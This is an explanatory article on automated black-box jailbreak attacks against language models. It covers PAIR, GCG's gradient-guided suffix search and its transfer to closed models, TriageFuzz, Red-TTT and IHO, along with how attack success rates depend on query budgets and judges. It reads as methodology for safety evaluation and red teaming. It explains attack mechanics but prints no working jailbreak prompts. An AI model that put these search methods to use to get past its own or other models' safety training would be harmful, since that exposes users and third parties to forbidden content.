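# Query-efficient black-box attacks as a test of language model safety

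## Black-box, white-box and template tests, and the success rate they report

A query-efficient black-box attack is an automated search for prompts that make a language model break its safety rules. The search uses only the model's replies and tries to succeed in as few queries as possible. AI companies and outside evaluators use such attacks to find failures that a fixed list of test questions misses, and they usually report the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate. Two tests of the same model can give very different rates because they differ in what the attacker can see, whether it can react to a refusal, and how many tries it gets.

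### Safety training, red teaming and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, but this does not reliably teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Developers add refusals later, in safety training, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained further to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

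*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered such comparisons from 324 US crowdworkers who were trying to make an assistant misbehave. They held open-ended conversations with it and, at each turn, chose the more harmful of two replies. Researchers call this red teaming, which means probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or by machine, usually in order to fix them. Across 38,961 attacks, RLHF models became harder to attack successfully as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while the three other kinds of model showed no such trend. Anthropic's earlier evaluations, which used fixed questions, had suggested that a prompt full of helpful, honest and harmless example conversations was an effective safeguard. Against live attackers, however, models with that prompt were not significantly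 more resistant than plain ones.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safety rules forbid. It differs from a prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, say that a jailbreak violates the intent of the model's designer, while a prompt injection violates the intent of its user.

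The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives two reasons why jailbreaks work on models that have had safety training. First, safety training may not cover every form of input that the model can understand, so a request in a rare language or an unusual encoding may get through. Second, the model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and attackers exploit that conflict, for instance through role-play.

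Companies often supplement refusal training by monitoring conversations and blocking harmful outputs before the user sees them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer midway, but the card's basic jailbreak evaluation tests the model without the full set of these safeguards. A test may target either the model alone or the whole system with its filters, and an attack that succeeds against the model alone may fail against the system.

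### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient shows how the output would shift if the input changed slightly, so the attacker can identify promising changes before trying them. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Sometimes these include log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word or word fragment, and the attacker can use them to tell when a model that refused had almost complied. Often the attacker sees only text.

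There is no agreed name for the middle case, in which the attacker sees probabilities as well as text. Nasr and colleagues count this as black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes log probabilities as "grey-box" access, along with limited views of the model's internal state. NIST treats log probabilities as a richer form of query access. The label "black-box" alone therefore doesn't show whether the attacker saw probabilities.

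Work on image recognition had shown how much this matters some years before chatbots became the target. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked a program that sorts photographs into categories. The aim was to alter a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet so that the program would assign it a chosen wrong label. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient that points the way. Ilyas and colleagues estimated it from queries. They added a pattern of random noise to the image, then subtracted the same pattern, and compared the probability of the wrong label in the two cases. Over n noise patterns the estimate is

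g ≈ 1/(2nσ) × Σᵢ [P(y | x + σuᵢ) − P(y | x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where x is the image, y the wanted label, uᵢ the i-th noise pattern and σ the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the probability pull the estimate in their direction. Each estimate uses 2n queries, so an attacker with a query budget, a largest permitted number of queries, can afford only so many steps. The budget stood for real limits such as time and money: by the paper's reckoning, a million-query attack on one commercial image filter would have cost about $2,400.

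The researchers then reduced the feedback available to the attack. With probabilities for every category, it succeeded on 99.2% of images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With the top label alone, it still succeeded on 90% of images, but the median was 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as with all the probabilities. Attacks on language models can succeed with far fewer queries even when the attacker sees only text, partly because a chatbot's reply contains more information than a label. A partial answer or the wording of a refusal can guide the next attempt.

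*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that such access rarely supports high confidence, because sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs and the results depend on which techniques the evaluator tries. A more efficient search finds more successful attacks with the same number of queries, but it still leaves most possible inputs untested.

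### Tests that react and tests that do not

Tests differ in how much access they need to the target and in whether they adapt to it. A template-based test puts each forbidden request into known jailbreak wordings or transformations, sends the results to the target and counts the failures. It needs only the target's replies, so it is as black-box as any attack. But it is static, because its prompts are set before the first query and don't change when the target refuses. An adaptive attack changes its next attempt in response to the target or its defence.

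| Test | What it uses from the target | Do replies shape the next attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | Weights, gradients or internal states | Usually, through the search on the model |
| Adaptive black-box attack | Outputs only | Yes |
| Template-based test | Outputs only, for scoring | No |

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of black-box test. It used PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites its prompt after each failure, and ten popular human-written templates, which were the same for every target.

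The word "adaptive" has a second use that can blur the distinction. Nasr and colleagues reserve it for attackers who redesign their method to counter a particular defence, which requires knowing how the defence works but not necessarily the model's weights. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box attacks because they assume knowledge of the defence. An attack that only reacts to refusals assumes no such knowledge, so anyone reporting an "adaptive" test should specify which kind they ran.

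Static tests are practical because anyone can give the same prompts to two models, or to one model a year later. Nasr and colleagues object to using them as proof of robustness. The prompts worked against some earlier model when they were published, and a developer can block them without stopping a new one. Prompts can also move between the categories in the table. NIST notes that an attacker may develop a prompt by white-box search on a model with public weights and then use it against a closed model, which researchers call transfer. If the attacker sends the prompt unchanged, this is a static black-box test of the closed model, even though the attacker used white-box access to another model to write it.

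### Attacker, target and judge

In most automated jailbreak tests, an attacker produces prompts, the target replies, and a judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether each reply counts as a success. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built an early version at DeepMind, described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

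Those questions did not depend on the chatbot's replies. The researchers then used the replies to shape new questions. In the most aggressive version, reinforcement learning rewarded the question-writer for each offensive answer, and the failure rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the question-writer had converged on one line of questioning that worked. The attack had become much more efficient but had lost most of its coverage, meaning the share of possible harms and attack strategies that a test explores. An evaluator may accept that loss when measuring how often an attacker can succeed, but not when compiling a list of faults to repair.

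Perez and colleagues' percentages count replies. Jailbreak studies usually count something else. They begin with a set of behaviours, each one a forbidden request, and let the attack try several prompts for each. Suppose there are N behaviours and a budget of Q queries apiece. Let Sᵢ be 1 if the judge records at least one success within those Q queries for behaviour i, and 0 if it records none. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

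ASR(Q) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate is the share of goals an attacker met, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

An invented case shows how far the budget can move it. Take 100 behaviours and an attack that simply sends the same prompt for each one again and again, relying on the randomness in the target's replies. For 10 behaviours each query has a 50% chance of success. For 50 others the chance is 2%, and for the remaining 40 it is zero. If a behaviour has success chance p per query, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in Q queries is 1 − (1 − p)^Q. Adding this up over the 100 behaviours gives the expected rates:

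| Query budget Q | Expected ASR | Expected share of all replies that succeed, with no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 19% | 6% |
| 90 | 52% | 6% |

At Q = 1, the easy behaviours supply five of the six expected successes. By Q = 90, the attack is expected to have succeeded on all ten of them and on about 42 of the 50 behaviours where it works only one time in fifty. The success rate rises from 6% to 52% even though the target stays the same and the attack learns nothing from earlier queries. An adaptive attack could raise the rate faster by spending its later queries on better prompts, but the two percentages alone would not show whether better prompts or more queries had made the difference. Anyone who quotes a success rate should therefore give the query budget with it. They should also name the judge, since a single false alarm among 90 replies is enough to turn a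 failure into a recorded success.

### What a failed search shows

A single verified jailbreak proves that the target can fail in that way, no matter how many attempts it took to find. A failed search proves much less. In the invented case, about eight of the 50 hard behaviours would look safe after 90 failed queries, although one in fifty prompts would succeed on each. The 40 behaviours with no successes resist this attack, but another attack might succeed on its first try.

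Perez and colleagues noted in 2022 that if no test case produces harm, the result is evidence of low risk only on the kinds of cases tested. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its attacks had found no universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI cautioned that this result "is not a certificate of safety."

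Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from red teaming that produces a measurement. An existence proof requires only one genuine failure, so the evaluator can choose whichever attack is most likely to find it. A measurement requires a defined set of behaviours, a stated budget and a judge whose errors are known, because the result is meant to generalise beyond the prompts tested. The same attack run can serve both purposes, but a run that proves a failure exists may be useless as a measurement.

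The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. That finding alone shows no improvement, but the effort required rose between two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, and over seven hours to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave such effort aside. They give the attacker ample computing power and ask only whether a defence can be broken, which is a sensible way to test a claim of robustness. Query efficiency, the number of queries an attack needs to find a jailbreak, is one measure of effort. It is easy to record, but it leaves out the computing used to prepare the attack and the human work of designing it, so a low count does not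 always mean that a jailbreak took little effort to find.

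## PAIR: an automated attack that needs tens of queries

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) showed in October 2023 that an automated search could find jailbreaks with tens of queries instead of hundreds of thousands. Researchers who published new attacks in 2026 still used it as a baseline. The results below come from the July 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, by Chao and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, who invented the method.

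### Why the researchers wanted fewer queries

In 2023 there were two main ways to find a jailbreak. People could write persuasive prompts by hand, which worked but was slow, depended on their ingenuity and exposed them to large amounts of harmful text. Or a program could search for a string of characters that made the model answer a request when added to it. The best-known such program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the target model's gradients to choose its changes, so it cannot attack a closed model directly. It also needs a very large number of queries, and the strings it produces are usually unintelligible.

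Chao and colleagues wanted a stress test that avoided both sets of drawbacks, and they argued that language models could not be trusted in safety-critical work without one. They were inspired by social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up secrets. PAIR uses a language model to write prompts in ordinary language, like those of a manipulative user. An evaluator can therefore read a successful prompt and see what sort of argument got past the target's refusal training.

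*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives more practical reasons for seeking efficiency. Companies that sell access to models charge for each query and limit how fast a customer can send them. They also watch for abuse and may slow down or suspend an account after repeated failed jailbreak attempts. An evaluator inside an AI company does not risk suspension but still benefits from an efficient attack, because they can test more behaviours with the same amount of computing.

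### Propose, query, judge, revise

PAIR's attacker is itself a language model. It receives the forbidden request with general instructions on how to approach it, and proposes a prompt. The program sends this prompt to the target. The judge scores the prompt and reply 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for anything else. After a 0, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score, writes a short assessment of how to improve, and proposes a new prompt. The loop ends at the first success or when it reaches the query limit.

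The attacker can read its earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation. PAIR therefore tests whether a single message can jailbreak the target. Its results do not cover attacks that build up over several turns.

Chao and colleagues call one line of successive revisions a stream. PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each with at most K attempts, so it sends at most N × K queries per behaviour. They used N = 30 and K = 3, which allows up to 90 queries. The attacker writes the first 30 prompts before seeing any reply, and each stream can then revise its prompt twice. Some streams are instructed to use role-play, some logical argument and some appeals to authority. Role-play was the most productive.

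The researchers chose this split, which favours breadth over depth, after testing alternatives. When they let streams run to 12 attempts, jailbreaks were most likely to appear on the first or second, and later attempts added less and less. With more than 50 attempts per stream, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck in a loop. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from trying many different openings than from learning from refusals.

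PAIR's success rate also depended on the attacker model. Against Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with little safety training, PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviours with the open-weight model Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker, and that it was easier to make open models follow the required output format.

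Removing the worked examples from the attacker's instructions lowered success on Vicuna from 93% to 76%, and removing only the written assessment lowered it to 87%. The full version scored 93% in this comparison but 88% in the main results, with the same attacker and target. That five-point gap is about as large as the six-point drop from removing the assessment, so the drop is weak evidence that the assessment helps.

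### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

The main test used 100 behaviours from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, with ten behaviours in each of ten categories of misuse. The judge was Llama Guard, a public safety classifier that the PAIR researchers chose for its low false-alarm rate. They limited each reply to 150 tokens (words or word fragments) and set the target's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero.

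PAIR found jailbreaks for 88% of the behaviours on Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. It did far worse on Llama-2 (4%), Claude-1 (3%) and Claude-2 (0%), which Chao and colleagues attribute to more extensive safety training. These models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current ones from these rates.

Of the prompts that jailbroke GPT-4, 71% also worked unchanged on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro. At most 2% worked on Llama-2 or either Claude model, which had also resisted PAIR's own search.

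Setting the temperature to zero makes a test easier to repeat but hides failures that appear only when a model's replies vary. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama-2 each of 50 forbidden requests 100 times, without rewording them, at a common default temperature of 0.8. Their strictest automated judge recorded at least one success on 50% of the requests, and one of the researchers informally estimated the share at about 42%. The requests and settings differed from those in the PAIR test, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, PAIR's 4% on Llama-2 is not an upper limit on how often that model would fail in ordinary use.

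### Three rates with three meanings

Chao and colleagues set PAIR beside GCG and the ten human-written templates. The three rates describe different things:

| Attack | Tries per behaviour | What the rate means | Vicuna | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Up to 90 prompts, with a verdict on each reply | Share of behaviours with at least one success | 88% | 48% |
| GCG | One optimised string, after about 256,000 evaluations | Share of behaviours on which that string works | 56% | Needs weights |
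| Human templates | One prompt from each template | Average of ten separate success rates | 56% | 3% |

PAIR is scored as successful on a behaviour if any of its prompts works, whereas the template figure is the average of ten templates' separate success rates. If a behaviour had counted as broken whenever any template worked, the templates' 56% average on Vicuna could have been anything from 56% to 100%, so it does not show that PAIR beat the templates there. In a later comparison in *JailbreakBench*, which used a different judge, the most popular template alone succeeded on 90% of behaviours on Vicuna, and PAIR succeeded on 69%.

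The GPT-4 result is more robust. An average of 3% over ten templates means roughly 30 successes in 1,000 attempts. Even if each success was on a different behaviour, the templates would have worked on only about 30 of the 100 behaviours, or 35 if the average was rounded down, while PAIR worked on 48. The adaptive search therefore found failures in GPT-4 that a list of known jailbreaks would have missed. The researchers also picked the ten templates for their success, which favours the templates, though they warn that the comparison is not necessarily fair.

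A small change in the number of tries can reverse a ranking of attacks. On a version of Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt with a fixed science-fiction template. When the rewriting attack had up to 25 tries and the template had one, the rewriting attack led in success rate by 64% to 32%. When each had at most five tries, the template led by 66% to 16%. For the second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five streams to one, so the smaller budget may not account for the whole reversal.

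GCG's figure of 256,000 comes from 500 steps with 512 candidate strings at each. The search evaluates these candidates internally, and the judge does not score an answer to each one. *Graph of Attacks* (2025), which compares GCG with other methods under a cap of 256,000, acknowledges that GCG's count reflects optimisation steps and not direct queries, but treats the two as comparable. They are comparable as rough measures of computation, but not as chances to score a success, of which PAIR had up to 90 per behaviour and GCG had one.

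The results also depend on the test set. With Llama-2 as the target, GCG succeeded on 54% of 50 behaviours from AdvBench, an older collection, and PAIR on 10%. On the main 100 behaviours, GCG succeeded on 2% and PAIR on 4%. PAIR needs fewer queries on both sets, but the results do not establish that it finds more jailbreaks than GCG on a well-defended model.

### What a jailbreak costs when failures count

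Chao and colleagues measured efficiency as "queries per success", the average number of queries in the searches that found a jailbreak. This average excludes the queries used in failed searches, so a low figure doesn't mean that a model is easy to break. PAIR averaged 13.7 queries per success on Claude-1 and 23.7 on GPT-4, but it found a jailbreak in only three of 100 searches on Claude-1.

A fuller measure divides all the queries an attack sends by the number of jailbreaks it finds. Let s be the share of behaviours on which the attack succeeds, q the queries per success and B the budget. PAIR stops only when it succeeds or runs out of attempts, so each failed search should use the whole budget. For every success there are (1 − s)/s failures, and the cost per jailbreak is

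C = q + B × (1 − s)/s

For GPT-4 this gives 23.7 + 90 × 52/48, or about 121 queries. For Claude-1 it gives 13.7 + 90 × 97/3, or about 2,924. The same calculation for all seven targets gives:

| Target | Success rate | Reported queries per success | Queries per jailbreak, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
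| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | None | No jailbreak in 9,000 queries |

When failed attempts are counted, Claude-1 moves from needing the second-fewest queries per jailbreak to needing the most of any target on which PAIR succeeded. Its reported figure is low because of a selection effect, since the few behaviours that PAIR could break took few queries. The exact number of queries per jailbreak is uncertain because it rests on three successes. If the 100 behaviours were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even at 8.5%, a jailbreak would take nearly 1,000 queries, about eight times the figure for GPT-4.

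The assumption about failed searches holds up fairly well. When *JailbreakBench* reran PAIR, the attack found no jailbreaks for Llama-2 and used an average of 88 queries per behaviour, close to the full 90. On GPT-4 it succeeded on 34% of behaviours and averaged 51 queries per behaviour, or 150 per jailbreak. An average of 51 is too low for every failed search to have used 90 queries. The attack probably stopped some searches early because its own judge recorded a success that the benchmark's separate judge later rejected.

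"Queries per success" can also undercount the queries sent in successful searches. The reported average on Vicuna is 10, but PAIR's first round contains 30 prompts. If the program sends all 30 at once, it has used 30 queries even when the fifth one works. A sample record in *JailbreakBench* lists 30 queries in total and 5 "to jailbreak". Counting every query sent, the average on Vicuna would be at least 42 per jailbreak instead of 22. An attacker could avoid the extra queries by sending prompts one at a time, but the search would then take longer.

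An attacker who wants any jailbreak can use fewer queries by giving up early on behaviours that are hard to elicit, since most successes come in the first attempts. An evaluator who did the same would lose coverage, because the long, mostly unsuccessful searches show where the target model is robust.

### Queries, money, computing time and detection

PAIR also needed less time and hardware than GCG. With Mixtral attacking Vicuna, Chao and colleagues recorded an average of 34 seconds and $0.026 in fees for PAIR, which didn't need a graphics processor (GPU). GCG took 1.8 hours on a high-end GPU and used 72 GB of its memory. By their counts, GCG used about 25,600 times as many queries as a successful PAIR search but ran for only about 190 times as long, because a GPU can evaluate many candidate strings together. The query ratio therefore overstates PAIR's speed advantage by a factor of more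 than 100.

The monetary cost of an attack depends on the number and length of the prompts and replies, and on the cost of running the attacker and judge models. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that when a comparison gives each attack an equal number of target replies, the attacks may still use very different amounts of computing.

Query counts can also leave out preparation. In the *JailbreakBench* tests, an attack that combines a hand-tuned template with random search averaged two queries on Vicuna and three on GPT-3.5, but these averages exclude the queries its designers used to optimise the template and find a good starting point.

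*Graph of Attacks* suggests that an attack with fewer queries may be harder to detect, which is plausible if a provider looks for accounts with many refused requests. In that case the failed searches matter most, and the 13.7 queries reported for Claude-1 are especially misleading, because nearly all of the 2,924 queries behind each jailbreak were unsuccessful. But a provider that reads individual prompts could catch a blatant attack on its first query.

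### Doing more with a small budget

Researchers have since tried to get more out of each query, for example by working out in advance which changes to a prompt are worth testing. Chen and colleagues based their attack, TriageFuzz, on two observations: a small part of a prompt usually accounts for a refusal, and different models tend to refuse the same prompts. TriageFuzz examines the internal states of an open model to estimate which part of the prompt is causing the refusal, and concentrates its revisions there. It doesn't need access to the target model's internal states.

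The researchers counted every query to the target and reported success at several small query budgets. With 25 queries per behaviour, TriageFuzz succeeded on 84% of behaviours on GPT-4o and PAIR on 61.5%. The gap was wider on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where TriageFuzz succeeded on 80.5% and PAIR on 28%. With only ten queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TriageFuzz succeeded on 47.5% and PAIR on 6.5%.

To achieve these savings, TriageFuzz has to run the open model locally, and the researchers used a GPU with 96 GB of memory. Chen and colleagues consider the extra computing worthwhile for finding a target's worst failures. However, their commercial targets dated from 2024 or earlier, so the high rates do not carry over to the models of late 2026.

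*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) offers some evidence from a newer target, using an attack that gives the attacker more detailed feedback from the judge. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the attack succeeded on 14% of behaviours with five queries and 31% with 40. TAP, a successor to PAIR that explores a branching tree of prompts and drops the unpromising branches, reached 25% with 40. On five open models, the new attack averaged 84.4% with ten queries and gained only 2.4 points from 30 more. A single small query budget can therefore be enough to rank weak targets but miss more than half of the successes that the same attack would find on a strong target with more queries.

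PAIR's attacker can read its past failures, but its weights never change. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the attacker during the search. After each round of attempts, it adjusts a small set of added weights so that the attacker becomes more likely to write prompts like its best ones so far. It resets these weights before each new behaviour. The paper compares this attacker with one that starts out identical and draws the same number of prompts without learning.

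With 120 prompts per behaviour, learning raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4% across three kinds of attacker and four targets. The gain ranged from 9 to 23 percentage points across the 12 combinations. The learning attacker also succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the behaviours on which the unchanging attacker had failed. In one combination, the unchanging attacker needed about 17 times as many prompts to match the learning attacker.

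The budget of 120 counts only the prompts that the attacker writes. Hu and colleagues also ask the target model to grade each of its replies. If each grade takes one call, the target handles about 240 queries per behaviour. The result is good evidence that learning makes better use of a given number of prompts, but it overstates the saving for anyone who can make only a limited number of calls to the target.

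Hu and colleagues also tested PAIR with 120 prompts. Its success rate averaged about 14%, compared with 55.9% for drawing many prompts from the same attackers. They infer that feeding past replies back to an attacker is less effective than retraining it. However, all their attackers were versions of one small model with seven billion parameters, which may be poor at using such feedback. Against Llama-3-8B, PAIR averaged 13% in their tests with 120 prompts, while Chen and colleagues had recorded 29.5% with only 25 queries, using a different judge. Such differences in set-up are common. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), researchers usually test each black-box attack under its own budget and search procedure.

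## White-box and black-box attacks compared on equal budgets

PAIR's designers compared up to 90 scored prompts with one optimised string from GCG, so their results could not show how much an attacker gains from seeing a model's weights. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), at the Technical University of Munich, came closer to a fair comparison in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. They scored 512 replies per behaviour for GCG, for a larger version of PAIR and for their own attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which they propose as a standard test of robustness. IHO uses only the target's replies, yet it beat GCG on every target where both could run. This is weaker evidence against white-box testing than it seems, because the attacks pursued different goals and did very different amounts of work outside the 512 scored replies.

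### How GCG uses gradients

GCG leaves the forbidden request unchanged and adds a suffix, which was 20 tokens long in the original experiments. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for suffixes that make the reply open by agreeing to the request. A language model writes each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that begins by agreeing is likely to go on to the forbidden content.

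Let x be the whole prompt, including the suffix, and let y₁, …, y_H be the tokens of the wanted opening. GCG tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The loss falls as the opening becomes more likely. If the opening has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50%, the whole opening has a probability of about 0.1% and a loss of 6.9. If the suffix raises each probability to 90%, the opening's probability rises to 35% and the loss falls to about 1.1.

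Zou and colleagues chose a suffix goal in which the model opens its reply by agreeing to the request and repeating it. They also considered targeting a complete harmful answer, word for word, but a request has many possible answers, and a suffix built for one of them would not help with other requests. Another option was to target only a first word of agreement, but a suffix can achieve that by changing the subject to something harmless.

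The next difficulty is that an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot make a word slightly different. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. For each position in the suffix, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if another token stood there. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Keep the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible single-token changes.
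2. Pick 512 of these changes at random.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 changed prompts and compute the exact loss.
4. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and start again from there.

The gradient-guided search makes 256,000 evaluations in 500 steps, which is the number used in the PAIR comparison. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, so a search without gradients would have to choose among hundreds of thousands of possible changes at every step, with nothing to indicate which were better.

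GCG's strength does not come from gradients alone. AutoPrompt, an older method, also used gradients, but it chose one position before each step and tried replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B reproduce 25% of a set of harmful strings exactly, while GCG achieved 88%.

GCG can also sum the loss over several requests or models to find one suffix that works on all of them. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 behaviours, and it worked for 98% of 100 new behaviours on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B.

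### Transfer to models with hidden weights

To test transfer to closed models, Zou and colleagues optimised three suffixes on open models, made a fourth by joining the three, and tried all four on 388 behaviours. They counted an attack on a behaviour as successful if any of the suffixes worked.

| Closed target | Request alone | Best of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
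| Claude-1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude-2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

The PaLM-2 figure is generous to the attack, since that model had eight chances to fail on each prompt and the others had one. For the other targets, the attack needed at most four queries per behaviour, fewer than PAIR averaged even in its successful searches. The hundreds of thousands of evaluations all ran on open models, so the closed model's provider could neither see nor charge for them.

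Transfer depends on how much the two models have in common. Zou and colleagues suggest that their suffixes worked well on the GPT models because the open model Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search, then declined while the loss on the open models kept falling, probably because the suffixes had overfitted to the open models.

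### An affirmative opening is a weak proxy for harm

GCG's loss depends only on the opening of the reply. If a model agrees and then refuses, writes nonsense or gives a useless answer, the loss is just as low as for a full harmful reply. The loss can also stay high when the attack has worked, because the model may comply in words other than the chosen opening. *ECHO* (2026) calls this objective a "compliance proxy" and replaces it with a score for how harmful the reply is. The score comes from a small model that learned from three larger judges on 29,744 replies. With this change, the attack no longer needs gradients or probabilities from the target.

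Early experimenters also often used a crude measure of success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed a rule from Zou and colleagues, under which an attack succeeds if the reply contains none of a list of stock phrases. Under this rule, gibberish counts as a jailbreak, and a complete answer counts as a refusal if it mentions that the act is illegal.

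*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that when attacks are scored by phrase-matching, the length of the reply alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. It also counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. It proposes a common test with 510 behaviours, a fixed reply length of 512 tokens and one trained judge for everything except copyright, where a program checks for the protected text. The judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the answer is wrong, so that a target does not look safe merely because it is incompetent.

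HarmBench tested 18 attacks on 33 models and found that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within model families, robustness did not depend on size between 7 and 70 billion parameters, although Ganguli and colleagues had found in 2022 that larger RLHF models were harder for people to attack. GCG was the most effective attack on well-defended models such as Llama-2, but producing one prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on a high-end GPU.

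HarmBench's success rate covers only the finished prompts and does not include the work an attack did to produce them. It could therefore standardise the judging without equalising the attackers' effort.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a model against GCG prompts, which they updated throughout training. GCG's success rate was 5.9% on the resulting model, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B. The training helped less against PAIR and similar attacks. A developer who tested only with GCG would have overestimated the model's robustness, even though GCG had full access to the weights.

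### IHO trains its attacker on a judge's scores

Limbach and colleagues took inspiration from AutoAttack, a standard attack that had made robustness results for image classifiers comparable. They wanted an equivalent for language models that would also run against targets with filters. Such a target often has no usable gradient, because the attacker cannot compute how a change in the prompt would affect the filter's decision to block.

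IHO starts from Inpainting, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. Its attacker is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. Inpainting gives this model an affirmative reply and has it fill in a prompt that could have led to such a reply. The attacker in Inpainting never changes, whereas IHO retrains it in cycles:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts for 60 training behaviours, an average of 256 for each.
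2. The target answers, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores every answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other answers score more the more specific and convincing they are.
3. For each behaviour, the program pairs the top-scoring 3% of prompts with the bottom 3%. It discards any top prompt that scores below 0.35.
4. The attacker trains on these pairs and then writes new prompts for the next cycle.

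The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(p⁺)/π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻)/π₀(p⁻)) ] )

Here p⁺ is the prompt with the higher score and p⁻ the one with the lower, π is the probability the attacker now assigns to a prompt, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss penalizes departures from the original attacker. The loss falls when the attacker becomes more likely to write p⁺ and less likely to write p⁻. IHO computes gradients only through its own attacker and uses the target only for its replies.

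After six cycles, the researchers froze the attacker. They then sampled 512 prompts from it for each of 100 *JailbreakBench* behaviours, 60 used in training and 40 held out, and sent the prompts to the target.

### Results with 512 scored replies

The scaled-up baselines are GCG+, which samples many replies for each suffix, and PAIR+, which writes 512 prompts instead of PAIR's usual 90. A behaviour counts as broken if at least one of the 512 replies scores above a threshold, which is 0.8 in the main results. The table gives the rates on the 60 training behaviours at that threshold and at a looser one.

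| Target | Score needed | GCG+ | PAIR+ | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0.8 | 68% | 68% | 88% |
| Qwen-32B | 0.5 | 95% | 98% | 100% |
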